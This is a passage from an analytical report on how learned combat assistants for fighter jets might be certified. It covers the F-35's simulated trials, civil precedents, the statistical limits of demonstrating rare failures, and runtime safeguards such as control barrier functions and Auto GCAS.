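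The F-35 programme had to finish an initial operational test before a decision on full-rate production. In the air, the test team dropped bombs, fired missiles and flew missions with two, four or eight F-35s. The other part of the test, in a simulator, covered missions that no range could host. It required 64 trials, or 42 per cent of all the required mission trials, according to the 2022 edition of DOT&E's annual article *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. The F-35s would defend airspace against other aircraft in 11 of these trials and against cruise missiles in 22. In the other 31, they would fight their way through layered defences, attacking enemy aircraft, ground targets and missile batteries in a single mission. In 2020, DOT&E considered the simulator the only adequate place to evaluate the F-35, short of a real war with a comparable power.

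Getting the simulator ready took six years longer than planned. The F-35 program office took the work over from Lockheed Martin in 2015, gave it to a government team and expected completion in 2017. DOT&E's 2021 article attributes the delay to the difficulty of joining so many models together, which the team had underestimated. The program also made validation harder in 2017 by cancelling some flight-test points to save time. According to DOT&E's article for that year, these included points the program needed to validate the simulation.

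GAO reported that in August 2020 the program office found that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35 and barred it from further testing until engineers fixed it. Three research institutions then reviewed the project and concluded in May 2021 that it was achievable but needed more money and staff. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022) listed 54 open deficiencies as of December 2021, 32 of which the team had to fix before the trials. By October 2022, only two of the essential fixes were left.

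Engineers validated the simulation by first comparing the model of each component with recordings from F-35 flights, and then checking that the models still behaved correctly when they interacted. The Georgia Tech Research Institute built tools for this work and used them on the aircraft's individual systems and on sensor fusion, the software that combines readings from several sensors into one picture (GTRI, 2022). Flight data are noisier than simulated data, so the engineers had to separate measurement noise from real errors in the model.

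The flight data came from instrumented aircraft and radar emulators on open ranges. DOT&E warned in 2020 that without such data the simulator "could provide misleading results" to commanders, buyers and Congress. The simulator therefore depended on the same ranges whose shortcomings it was meant to make up for. Engineers could compare a simulated F-35 radar with a real one, but they had no live version of the densest battles. For those, they relied on having validated the pieces and the connections between them.

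The project sped up in late 2022, when the operational test team joined the validation work and took over management of the simulator. AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre, quotes the Australian officer who led the team's simulator work as saying that this accelerated accreditation. The change brought in people with flight-test experience, but it also meant that those waiting to use the simulator were helping to check it. The program's executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. DOT&E's 2023 article records 65 remaining deficiencies against the requirements, some in the F-35 model and some in the models of enemy systems. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds, judged that the tests would still be adequate and let the trials go ahead.

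The test team finished all 64 trials by 21 September. The runs for record had taken less than three weeks, after six years of delay. Almost all of the time was spent on building the simulator and showing that it could be trusted, so using simulation will not necessarily make certification quick.

DOT&E combined the simulated and live results in a classified report in February 2024. According to DOT&E's 2024 article, the report supported a review by the Pentagon's acquisition board, after which the under secretary for acquisition approved full-rate production in March. The approval had little practical effect. Breaking Defense's *F-35 program completes key combat simulations, could pave way for full-rate production* (2023) noted that Lockheed Martin had already built more than 900 F-35s and that approval would probably not change the production rate much. The same article quotes General Mark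 Kelly, then head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, calling the simulator "very accurate", but he gave no figures. Because the results are classified, outsiders cannot check the simulator's accuracy.

An accredited simulator also goes out of date. When the F-35 gets new software, the simulator needs a new F-35 model, and engineers have to validate it again. In 2024, DOT&E expected accreditation of the next version in fiscal year 2026. A year later, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* put the date in early fiscal 2027. The program had a contract for only one more F-35 model after the release planned for the following year. DOT&E called this "unacceptable" and asked for a funded model for every new release. A combat assistant that relies on the jet's sensors would have the same problem, because a radar update could change the assistant's inputs even if the assistant stayed the same.

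The trials are limited in what they can prove about combat assistants, partly because human pilots flew them. Trimble, in *F-35 Program Finishes Long-Delayed Simulated Mission Trials*, identifies the pilots as operational test pilots. They were qualified and had years of real flying experience, so nobody had to ask whether they would behave strangely outside the simulator.

The second is that the trials served operational test, not airworthiness certification. Airworthiness authorities in the US services separately set the F-35's speed and maneuvering limits. They based the limits for the Air Force version on flight measurements of structural loads, weapon release and flutter, a vibration that can build up until it breaks a wing or tail. The program wanted clearance to Mach 1.6 and 9 g, but in 2017 the authorities had still not approved all of it. Success in a simulated battle could not have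 shown whether the aircraft was safe at those limits.

### Automatic landing: estimating errors too rare to see

Civil aviation provides a precedent for using simulation to support a finding that an aircraft is safe. Airliners have landed automatically in passenger service since 1965. Automatic landing systems are most useful in fog, when pilots may see the runway only at the last moment or not at all. The European agency EASA's *Certification Specifications for All Weather Operations* limits how often such a system may land badly. On a 45-metre-wide runway, the outer wheels may touch down more than 21 metres from the centreline in no more than about one landing in a million, averaged over all conditions. When one condition, such as crosswind, is at its worst permitted value, the limit is one in 100,000.

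No manufacturer can fly enough landings to count events that rare. Engineers therefore build a model of the aircraft, its landing software, the radio beam that guides it and the wind near the ground. They run the model many thousands of times, drawing the wind, turbulence, weight and beam error each time from distributions based on real measurements. They then estimate the probability of touching down beyond the limit, either by counting the simulated landings that do so or by fitting a curve to the touchdown points and extending it.

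Suppose an airliner's outer wheels are 5 metres from its own centreline, which leaves 16 metres for sideways error. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the runway, with standard deviation σ, the requirement is

P(error > 16 m) = 2 [1 − Φ(16/σ)] ≤ 10⁻⁶

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. One result in a million falls more than about 4.9 standard deviations from the centre, so σ can be at most about 3.3 metres.

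The flight tests only need to show whether the model has the right average and spread, which is a much smaller job than the simulation's. A hundred instrumented landings would be affordable and would typically measure σ to within about 7 per cent. But if the true σ were 7 per cent larger than the model's, the risk would be nearly five times the limit. The flights also provide little evidence about whether the curve keeps its shape far from the centre, where no one has landed. Engineers therefore need physical reasons to trust the model there, and they have fairly good ones. The landing software follows a known control law, the aircraft stays within a narrow range of speeds and angles, and gusts do not depend on what the software does.

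### ACAS X: advice optimised on simulated encounters

The second precedent is closer to a combat assistant because it involves tactical advice to a pilot. Airliners carry a system called TCAS II that tells the crew to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed a successor, ACAS X, for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain the method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*.

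The engineers describe each situation, *s*, by a few numbers, including the difference in height, the two vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are close horizontally, and any advice already given. They attach costs to outcomes. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, costs by far the most. An alert costs a little, and reversing an earlier instruction costs somewhat more. A computer then finds the advice, *a*, with the lowest expected total cost:

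J(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

Here *C* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability that the next situation will be *s′*, and *J* is the lowest expected cost from there on. The calculation starts at the moment the aircraft meet and works backwards, filling in a table that the aircraft's computer later consults. Reinforcement learning has essentially the same aim, with rewards in place of costs, but ACAS X's designers wrote down the probabilities and calculated the answer.

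The laboratory needed realistic encounters to test the table, but real near-collisions are too rare to supply them. Kochenderfer, Edwards and colleagues (2010), in *Airspace Encounter Models for Estimating Collision Risk*, used months of US radar recordings, which contained hundreds of thousands of occasions when aircraft came fairly close. They measured how often each combination of height, speed, turn and climb occurred, and how those quantities changed from moment to moment. A computer can use these statistics to generate any number of new encounters that resemble the recorded ones without copying them.

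Analysts simulate each encounter with the system on and again with it off. The usual measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 0.1 would mean that the system prevents nine in ten of these near collisions. Since ACAS X only advises, the simulation has to include a pilot, and the standard assumption is that the pilot responds after five seconds with a pull or push of a quarter of a g. The result would overstate the benefit for crews who respond more slowly or ignore the advice. In these simulations, ACAS X was safer than TCAS II and gave fewer unnecessary alerts. Flight tests of a prototype began in 2013, and the industry standard followed in 2018.

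### How far the precedents reach

| | What simulation helped to judge | Live data behind the model | Adversary | Who or what made the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing | Airworthiness: how often landings exceed set limits | Instrumented landings of the same aircraft, and wind measurements | None | Conventional control software |
| ACAS X | Safety of advice given to pilots | Months of radar recordings of ordinary traffic, and prototype flights | None | An optimised table, with a pilot carrying out the advice |
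| F-35 trials | Usefulness in combat | Instrumented F-35 flights, some against radar emulators | Yes, simulated | Human pilots |
| Missile-evasion agent | Both safety and usefulness in combat | A few flights against simulated missiles | Yes, simulated | Learned software |

The precedent of automatic landing helps the advocates most on airworthiness. As they do for landings, engineers could run many thousands of simulations of a missile-evasion agent's effect on the jet's height and loads, then fly a hundred or so manoeuvres to check the average and the spread. The main weakness is in estimating rare extremes from the observed spread. A landing system makes small corrections around a fixed path, but an evasion agent may suddenly choose a different manoeuvre, so its errors need not follow a smooth curve.

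ACAS X is the natural model for an assistant that only gives advice, such as the Brazilian kill-probability program. However, its testers had an enormous body of recorded traffic, and no air force has hundreds of thousands of recorded missile engagements. A more important difference is that nobody in the ACAS X recordings was trying to collide. Averaging over conditions makes sense for both civil systems because next year's winds and traffic will be much like last year's. In combat, the enemy has some control over which conditions occur. Suppose an agent survives every simulated engagement except those with one geometry, which makes up 1 per cent of the runs. Its average survival rate is 99 per cent, but an enemy who discovers that geometry will try to create it every time, and the average will no longer predict how often the agent survives.

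Advocates reasonably argue that simulation is also the best way to find the geometries in which an agent is weak before an enemy does, because testers can search for the engagements in which it does worst instead of sampling typical ones. They add that human pilots also have habits an enemy can exploit, and that air forces send them into combat without measuring their failure rates to one in a million. But a search can only find weaknesses that the simulated enemy can exploit, so the argument depends on how good that enemy is.

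The F-35 trials did include an adversary, and they show that a defence department will accept simulated battles as the only evidence for conditions it cannot create. But simulation did not provide most of the evidence, because 58 per cent of the mission trials and all the weapons trials took place in the air. AFOTEC calls the simulator a supplement to open-air testing.

None of the three precedents combines a learned decision-maker with an enemy who adapts. The advocates can answer that someone has to be first, and that the F-35's testers accepted battles they could not check because the alternative was to know nothing about them. That is a strong argument for running the simulations and showing the official the results, but it does not establish that the results are good enough for approval. The best available evidence may still be too weak, and the official can then limit the assistant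 to the conditions the flights have covered or keep it out of service.

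## The case that testing cannot demonstrate very rare failures

When a failure would kill people, authorities want it to be very rare, and sceptics about testing argue, partly from arithmetic, that no practical number of trials can show that it is. Two pairs of researchers published this argument separately in 1993. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, were NASA engineers writing about computers that control aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also drew examples from trains, air traffic control and nuclear power. Neither pair claimed that safe software was impossible to write. Littlewood and Strigini allowed that a team following the best practice might succeed, but thought that no one would know until the software had been in use for a very long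 time.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose an assistant fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and one failure does not make another more or less likely. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

An authority wants to know that the rate is below some limit, *L*. It asks for a clean record so long that software failing at rate *L* would have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing it:

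e^(−LT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln 20 / L ≈ 3 / L

Under the zero-failure rule, testers who want to claim a failure rate below *L* per hour with 95 per cent confidence need about 3/*L* hours without a failure, in conditions representative of service. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress that this confidence measures how severely the test challenges bad software. It is not a 95 per cent probability that the software is good enough.

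An airworthiness bulletin, the US Air Force's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2017), uses an example fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year, which would be about 400 fighters at 250 hours each. For that fleet, the rule gives:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Years of flying by the whole fleet | Years for one aircraft flying day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
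| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 3 | 34 |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million | 30 | 340 |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 30,000 | 340,000 |

Test programmes are tiny by comparison. If the half-dozen *Have Remy* flights had each lasted two hours without a failure, they would have supported a claim of a failure rate below one every four hours.

All the test hours must come from the same version of the software. A single failure raises the required hours from 3/*L* to about 4.7/*L*, and in practice the developer would fix the fault, which creates a new version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, so testers cannot simply count the old hours toward the new version.

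Extrapolating from the trend as developers remove bugs may not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. For one of them, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Developers find the most frequent bugs first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

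### Counting engagements instead of hours

Combat tests usually produce a number of engagements, each of which the assistant survives or doesn't. If the probability of failure is *p* each time and the engagements are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

Sixty-four flawless trials, the number of simulated missions in the F-35's operational test, would therefore support only a claim that the failure probability is below about 4.6 per cent. A hundred, roughly the number of *Have Remy* test points, would lower that limit to about 3 per cent. These figures illustrate the rule and are not reported results.

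Such numbers may be enough for operational test. An air force that wants at least 90 per cent of its jets to survive a certain missile needs only 29 successes in a row. But if the same engagements are used to show that the assistant won't fly the jet into the ground, a limit of 3 per cent would permit up to 30 crashes in 1,000 uses. The sceptics' argument therefore weakens claims of airworthiness much more than claims of usefulness.

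The trials also have to be independent, so a hundred runs against one missile from similar starting positions provide less evidence than a hundred varied ones. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results in which small departures from independence changed the conclusions significantly.

### What a faster simulator adds

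Since 1993, computing has changed one part of the argument, which is how long the testing would take. Helsing reported that Centaur's training ran a million simulated hours in 72 hours. At that speed, a developer could run three million test hours in nine days. Three billion would take about 25 years on the same computers, or about one year on 25 times as many. Better methods of searching for rare failures could shorten that.

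Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that fast emulators have made very long tests feasible, but reply that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test set-up and the program that judges each result are completely trustworthy. In their 1993 paper, they had suggested accounting for such doubts cautiously, by assuming that the system fails whenever a modelling assumption is wrong. Under this approach, if an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the simulator conceals a serious fault in the assistant, the official's confidence can't rise above 90 per cent, however many simulated engagements the assistant survives.

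### What failure rates authorities ask for

The best-known civil figure for a catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) still gives it as the limit for flight control. One derivation, on the website MathPages, starts from a requirement that a given failure have less than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophic accident in 10 million flight hours. Dividing 1/100 by 10 million gives 10⁻⁹. Even at this rate, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and an airliner has many systems that could cause one.

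American military documents use larger numbers and treat them differently. *MIL-STD-882E*, the Department of Defense's system-safety standard, classes a mishap as catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, so losing a modern fighter would count even if the crew ejected. The standard's lowest probability level for a hazard that still exists is "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. The 2017 Air Force bulletin applies that figure to each flight hour or sortie.

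The one-in-a-million threshold helps determine who has to accept the risk, not whether a system passes. Under the bulletin, a programme manager can accept a catastrophic risk below 10⁻⁶. Between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the decision goes to the executive in charge of a group of programmes, and above that to the service's acquisition executive. The threshold has no deep justification. According to 2005 slides published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, a committee chose it, taking the number from munitions work, where it had seemed too small to approach.

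The services use the Department of Defense handbook *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (MIL-HDBK-516C) to draw up the criteria for each aircraft. It is guidance and cannot be cited as a requirement. *Risk Identification and Acceptance for Airworthiness Determinations* (2011), a US Air Force bulletin that has since been superseded, said that the handbook's previous edition dictated no level of safety, but that an aircraft meeting its criteria should have a predicted loss rate of 0.1 to 1 per 100,000 flight hours once mature. That rate, 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour, covers all the causes that designers can control, so an assistant could use only part of it. Actual losses were expected to be about ten times higher, according to the bulletin.

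A single death is classed as "critical" under Britain's RA 5812 but "catastrophic" under the American standard, so a probability attached to "catastrophic" in one system can't simply be applied in the other.

The American "improbable" threshold, 10⁻⁶, is a thousand times less strict than the civil figure. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason military requirements are often lower is that a simpler, more conservative design would be less likely to fail by itself but more likely to lose to an enemy. The example fleet would still need 30 years to demonstrate even 10⁻⁶.

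Software that acts only occasionally may need less testing, but the amount depends on how often it acts. If a missile-evasion agent takes control once in 1,000 flight hours, a limit of 10⁻⁶ fatal failures per hour permits one in 1,000 activations, and testers need about 3,000 activations without a fatal failure. In a war, the agent might activate every ten hours, and the same hourly limit would require about 300,000. A test based on the peacetime rate could therefore be a hundred times too short. Testers would also need separate evidence that the agent never takes control when it shouldn't.

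Civil authorities concluded in the 1980s that the available methods could not support failure rates as low as 10⁻⁹ for software. They therefore rely on disciplined development and checking, and do not ask developers to prove such rates by testing. Littlewood and Strigini object that this leaves the original requirement unproven. In 2011 they noted, with some frustration, that other engineers were citing their argument to defend the practice.

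### A pilot who can refuse the advice

An assistant that only gives advice may be allowed a much higher failure rate, because a bad recommendation does no harm unless the pilot follows it. Suppose the limit is one fatal crash from bad advice per million hours, and pilots reject 999 of every 1,000 dangerous recommendations. The assistant could then make one dangerous recommendation every 1,000 hours, and testers could demonstrate that rate with about 3,000 hours in which it made none. If pilots rejected only nine in ten, testers would need about 300,000 hours.

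The pilots' performance needs evidence too. By the same rule, they would have to catch all of about 3,000 dangerous recommendations to show that they miss fewer than one in 1,000. Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that the pilot is no more likely to err when the program does. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute such failures partly to inputs that are hard for every version. A confusing engagement could likewise mislead both the program and the pilot.

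Records of an adviser's mistakes also have to distinguish between kinds of mistake. A false alarm from a missile-warning adviser wastes a turn, while a missed warning can lose the jet. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied this problem for safety monitors in self-driving cars, which can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene. They found that logs that only counted failures could lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors tried to use the data cautiously.

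This reply is convincing for the Brazilian kill-probability program, because a wrong percentage mostly results in a wasted missile or a missed opportunity. It is much weaker for an agent that flies an evasive manoeuvre before the pilot can object.

### Starting from what is already known

The zero-failure rule uses only the test results. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor start with a prior belief about the failure rate and update it as results arrive. But when the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and assessors rarely know enough to justify a complete one. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate should, after 1,000 hours without failure, give only even odds on another 1,000.

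Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues extended for self-driving cars, asks the assessor for a much more limited belief, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁷". It then assumes the worst about everything the assessor has left open. With no failures in testing, the worst case puts the 90 per cent exactly at 10⁻⁷ and the other 10 per cent just above the limit the authority has set, where bad software is hardest to tell from good. The number of clean hours needed is then approximately

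n ≈ ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε)

Here *p* is the authority's limit, ε is the stricter rate the developers aimed for, θ is the prior confidence that they achieved it, and *c* is the final confidence wanted.

For a limit of 10⁻⁶, a design goal of 10⁻⁷, prior confidence of 90 per cent and a final confidence of 95 per cent, the logarithm is about 0.75. Dividing it by 9 × 10⁻⁷ gives roughly 830,000 hours, which would take the example fleet about eight years instead of 30. Prior confidence of only 50 per cent raises the requirement to 3.3 million hours, slightly more than under the zero-failure rule. Prior confidence of 95 per cent reduces it to zero, because the assessor already has the required confidence.

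So the saving depends on where the 90 per cent comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing it from the record of similar systems, checks on simple safety subsystems, and failure-free simulation. Simulation can therefore earn some credit, but only as much as the assessor trusts the simulator. The record of similar systems is harder to obtain. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses. Someone with no prior view of the method should give it a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding next time. For a developer with no earlier products, that is 50 per cent, which saves nothing. Reaching 90 per cent takes eight successes, and each would have to be a similar assistant known to meet the 10⁻⁷ goal. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that takes 30 million hours for each assistant.

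Carmakers are better placed because they can put many cars on the road, but *CUBICS* (2026) still calls it infeasible to prove safety by mileage alone. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that conservative Bayesian inference could make the amount of testing manageable if confidence is already fairly high, though each new software version would still need some time on the road.

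### Evidence from the design

Engineers trust a bridge that has never carried its maximum load because they understand how it works and have built in a margin. Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers can rarely trust software on the same grounds. Software tends to fail on particular, unobvious combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress gets too high, so designers cannot just make it twice as strong as necessary.

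People who make this case have more hope for small, simple programs, where analysis can sometimes show that a fault is absent. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes a way to combine such analysis with testing. The method calculates the exact failure probability for the paths through a program that are simple enough, and samples the rest at random. This could help with the code that hands control back to the pilot, but it would probably help much less with a neural network, which has few separate paths to analyse.

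A proof also applies only to a description of the world. Engineers might prove that an agent never commands more than 9 g in a mathematical model of the jet, but the real jet might respond differently. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought proof methods had improved, but they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

Adding a second learned agent and having the two check each other would not solve the problem either. Two programs that fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, should fail together about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli show that the true rate could be once in ten million hours without any joint failure appearing in 100 years of tests. Training in the same simulator is an obvious reason to expect agents to share mistakes.

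Design evidence can therefore support much of the claim for simple parts of an assistant, but very little of it for the learned tactics. Britain's nuclear industry faced the same difficulty. Under its guidelines at the time of the 1993 paper, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants relied on separate, redundant protection for any further reliability they needed. A runtime safeguard in a fighter would follow the same principle.

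### Representative hours and a changing enemy

The zero-failure rule works only if the test hours resemble the hours in service. A program's overall failure rate is an average over situations:

λ = Σ qᵢ fᵢ

where *qᵢ* is how often situation *i* arises per hour and *fᵢ* is the probability that the program fails in it. Testing never measures the *fᵢ* of every situation. It measures the sum, with the frequencies that happened to apply during the test. Littlewood and Strigini therefore insist that reliability belongs to a program in a particular environment, and say that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another.

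An enemy who looks for an assistant's weak spots changes how often each situation arises, and even a very long test may not find those weak spots first. If the evasion agent always crashes in a situation that arises once in 10 million hours, a three-million-hour test has about a 74 per cent chance of missing the flaw. An enemy who could create that situation about every 100 hours would make the crash 100,000 times more frequent.

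If the enemy could make every situation at most *K* times more common, the failure rate would be at most *K* times the tested limit, and testers could compensate by flying *K* times as long. With a *K* of 100, a limit of 10⁻⁶ would require 300 million hours. But a new missile creates situations that never occurred in the test, so no value of *K* is large enough. Zhao and colleagues' method for carrying evidence into a new environment helps when there is good reason to think the new one is less demanding, but an enemy tries to make it more demanding. Putting the assistant into service is also likely to prompt new tactics, so even a perfect record of past combat would describe opponents who had never faced it.

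Peacetime flying is much more stable, because crews use familiar ranges and fly similar exercises from year to year. A fleet could collect representative hours there, which would help show that the assistant is safe to train with. After 30 years and three million hours without a failure, the air force could claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour for that kind of flying, but the figure would not cover the first week of a war.

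## The case for certifying a safeguard instead of the learned software

If testing cannot show that learned software almost never makes a fatal mistake, engineers can try to keep its mistakes from being fatal by putting a runtime safeguard between it and the flight controls. The learned software may issue any command, but the safeguard blocks or changes those that would take the jet into the ground, past its load limits or out of its permitted airspace. Supporters of this approach want the authority to examine the safeguard thoroughly and ask for much less evidence about the learned software.

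Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* why this could make certification easier. The safeguard works from the aircraft's state and the latest command, regardless of whether a neural network or a human produced it. It doesn't have to choose good tactics, so there is less to verify. Developers can also retrain the learned software without verifying the safeguard again, because the safety argument already covers every possible command. Under the zero-failure rule, by contrast, each new version of the learned software would start again from zero hours.

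Certifying a safeguard also deals with part of the problem of a changing enemy, because the position of the ground doesn't depend on what the enemy does. If the safeguard can handle every command from the learned software, that includes commands provoked by an enemy.

Civil aviation has a standard for such designs. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function during its design. According to the AI Standards Hub entry for the standard, the safeguard's components must meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment sets. Developers therefore have to assure a smaller and simpler piece of software instead of the complex function.

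### How a safeguard takes over and hands back

Suppose the missile-evasion agent dives towards the ground. Many times a second, a monitor reads the jet's height, speed and attitude, along with the agent's latest command. It calculates what would happen if the jet followed that command for one more instant and then began a fallback manoeuvre, such as rolling upright and pulling up.

The switching condition is whether that recovery would clear the ground with some margin. If it would, the safeguard lets the command through. If not, it blocks the command and starts the fallback at once. This ensures that the jet is always in a position from which the fallback works.

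The designers also have to decide when the safeguard returns control to the agent. If it does so as soon as the danger has passed, control may switch back and forth near the limit. The safeguard can instead keep control until the jet meets a separate condition, such as being on a course clear of the terrain, or until a human gives control back to the agent.

### Control barrier functions

A switch gives the agent full control one moment and none the next. A control barrier function allows gentler corrections. It is a formula, *h*, that turns the aircraft's state, *x*, into a single number. The safe set consists of all the states in which *h*(*x*) is zero or more. The safeguard allows *h* to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

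dh/dt ≥ −γh

The constant γ sets how late the safeguard steps in. If this condition always holds, *h* can shrink towards zero but never drop below it. At each moment, the safeguard looks for the command *u* closest to the one the agent wanted:

minimise (u − u_wanted)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

If the agent's own command meets the condition, the safeguard leaves it alone.

Take a jet with its wings level, *d* metres above a minimum height and sinking at *s* metres per second. Suppose it can accelerate upwards at no more than 20 m/s², which is roughly a 3 g pull. It needs *s*²/40 metres to stop sinking, so a suitable function is

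h = d − s²/40

With an upward acceleration of *a*, *h* falls at a rate of *s*(1 − *a*/20). If γ is 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

a ≥ 20(1 − 0.5h/s)

At a sink rate of 100 metres per second, the jet needs 250 metres to level off. The table shows what happens if the agent commands zero acceleration, which would hold the jet at that sink rate.

| Height above the floor | h | Least upward acceleration allowed | Result |
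|---|---|---|---|
| 650 m | 400 | −20 m/s² | The command passes; even a steepening dive would |
| 450 m | 200 | 0 | The command only just passes |
| 350 m | 100 | 10 m/s² | The safeguard raises the command to 10 |
| 250 m | 0 | 20 m/s² | The safeguard commands the full pull |
| 200 m | −50 | More than the jet can produce | The jet will sink 50 m below the floor |

In the last row, the jet is still above the floor but can no longer avoid crossing it. A safeguard that checked only the height would detect the danger too late. Halving γ would make the safeguard start to resist the same descent at 650 metres instead of 450.

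A real fighter may be upside down, turning and losing speed, and engineers can rarely write a formula for *h* that covers all of this. Instead, the onboard computer can simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the jet's current state and use the smallest margin along the way as *h*.

### The Guardrails flights

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used this second method on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later flew *Have Remy*. Their safeguard, Guardrails, completed 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. The team believes it was the first safeguard based on control barrier functions to fly on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

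Guardrails' fallback is a level 180-degree turn. The onboard computer predicts how that turn would go and takes *h* from the prediction. It does not then search for the smallest correction, which would need too much computation for a model of this size. It mixes the pilot's command with the fallback command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The weight λ is close to zero when the jet is far from any limit and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe set. The constant β sets how quickly λ rises. If λ is 0.5 and the pilot asks for 1 g when the turn needs 2 g, the jet gets a command for 1.5 g.

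A human pilot supplied all the commands and deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, the team set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the pilot tried to fly past each in turn. In others, the pilot flew toward a geofence, a virtual boundary around forbidden airspace, or commanded far more than the permitted 4 g. The hardest tests combined all three kinds of limit.

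The jet stayed within its height limits and out of the forbidden airspace. It exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g because the real controls had a more complicated response than the modeled ones. When the pilot kept trying to fly below the floor, the jet bobbed up and down as control switched between the pilot and the fallback. Singletary and colleagues also found that Guardrails intervened fairly far above the floor, and that the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests.

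By the rule for counting engagements, 14 successes in a row would support only a claim that the failure probability is below about 19 per cent. The case for Guardrails therefore rests mainly on its mathematics, and the flights check whether its model of the aircraft is close enough to the real jet. In the model, the aircraft is a point, there is no wind and the nose points exactly in the direction of travel. The model worked well enough for these tests, which were flown at heights where an error would not have made the jet hit the ground.

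The mathematics covers commands from any source, so in principle it should not matter if a learned agent replaces the human. But the fallback assumes that the jet is banked less than 90 degrees, and an evasion agent may roll well past that. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a safeguard over a neural network, but only in simulation, using a detailed model of the X-62A built from flight data. The network's task was to hold a height, heading and speed, not to fight.

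### Safeguards already in service

Learned agents have flown the X-62A under an older kind of safeguard. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. That pilot can also disconnect the software at any time. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said every test had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

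This arrangement comes close to what the supporters want. An official on the December 2022 flights told AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, that the team could update an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights of DARPA's dogfighting project. Nobody could have recertified each version by conventional means in that time. Kohler adds that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, though this does not show how often the automatic trips activated. These were test flights over a controlled range with specially trained crews, so they set no precedent for a squadron at war.

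The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is in everyday service. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014 and to F-35s in 2019. According to *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014), the system detects an imminent crash by combining a digital terrain map with the jet's position and velocity. It then rolls the jet upright, pulls up (at 5 g in the F-16), and releases control once the path is clear.

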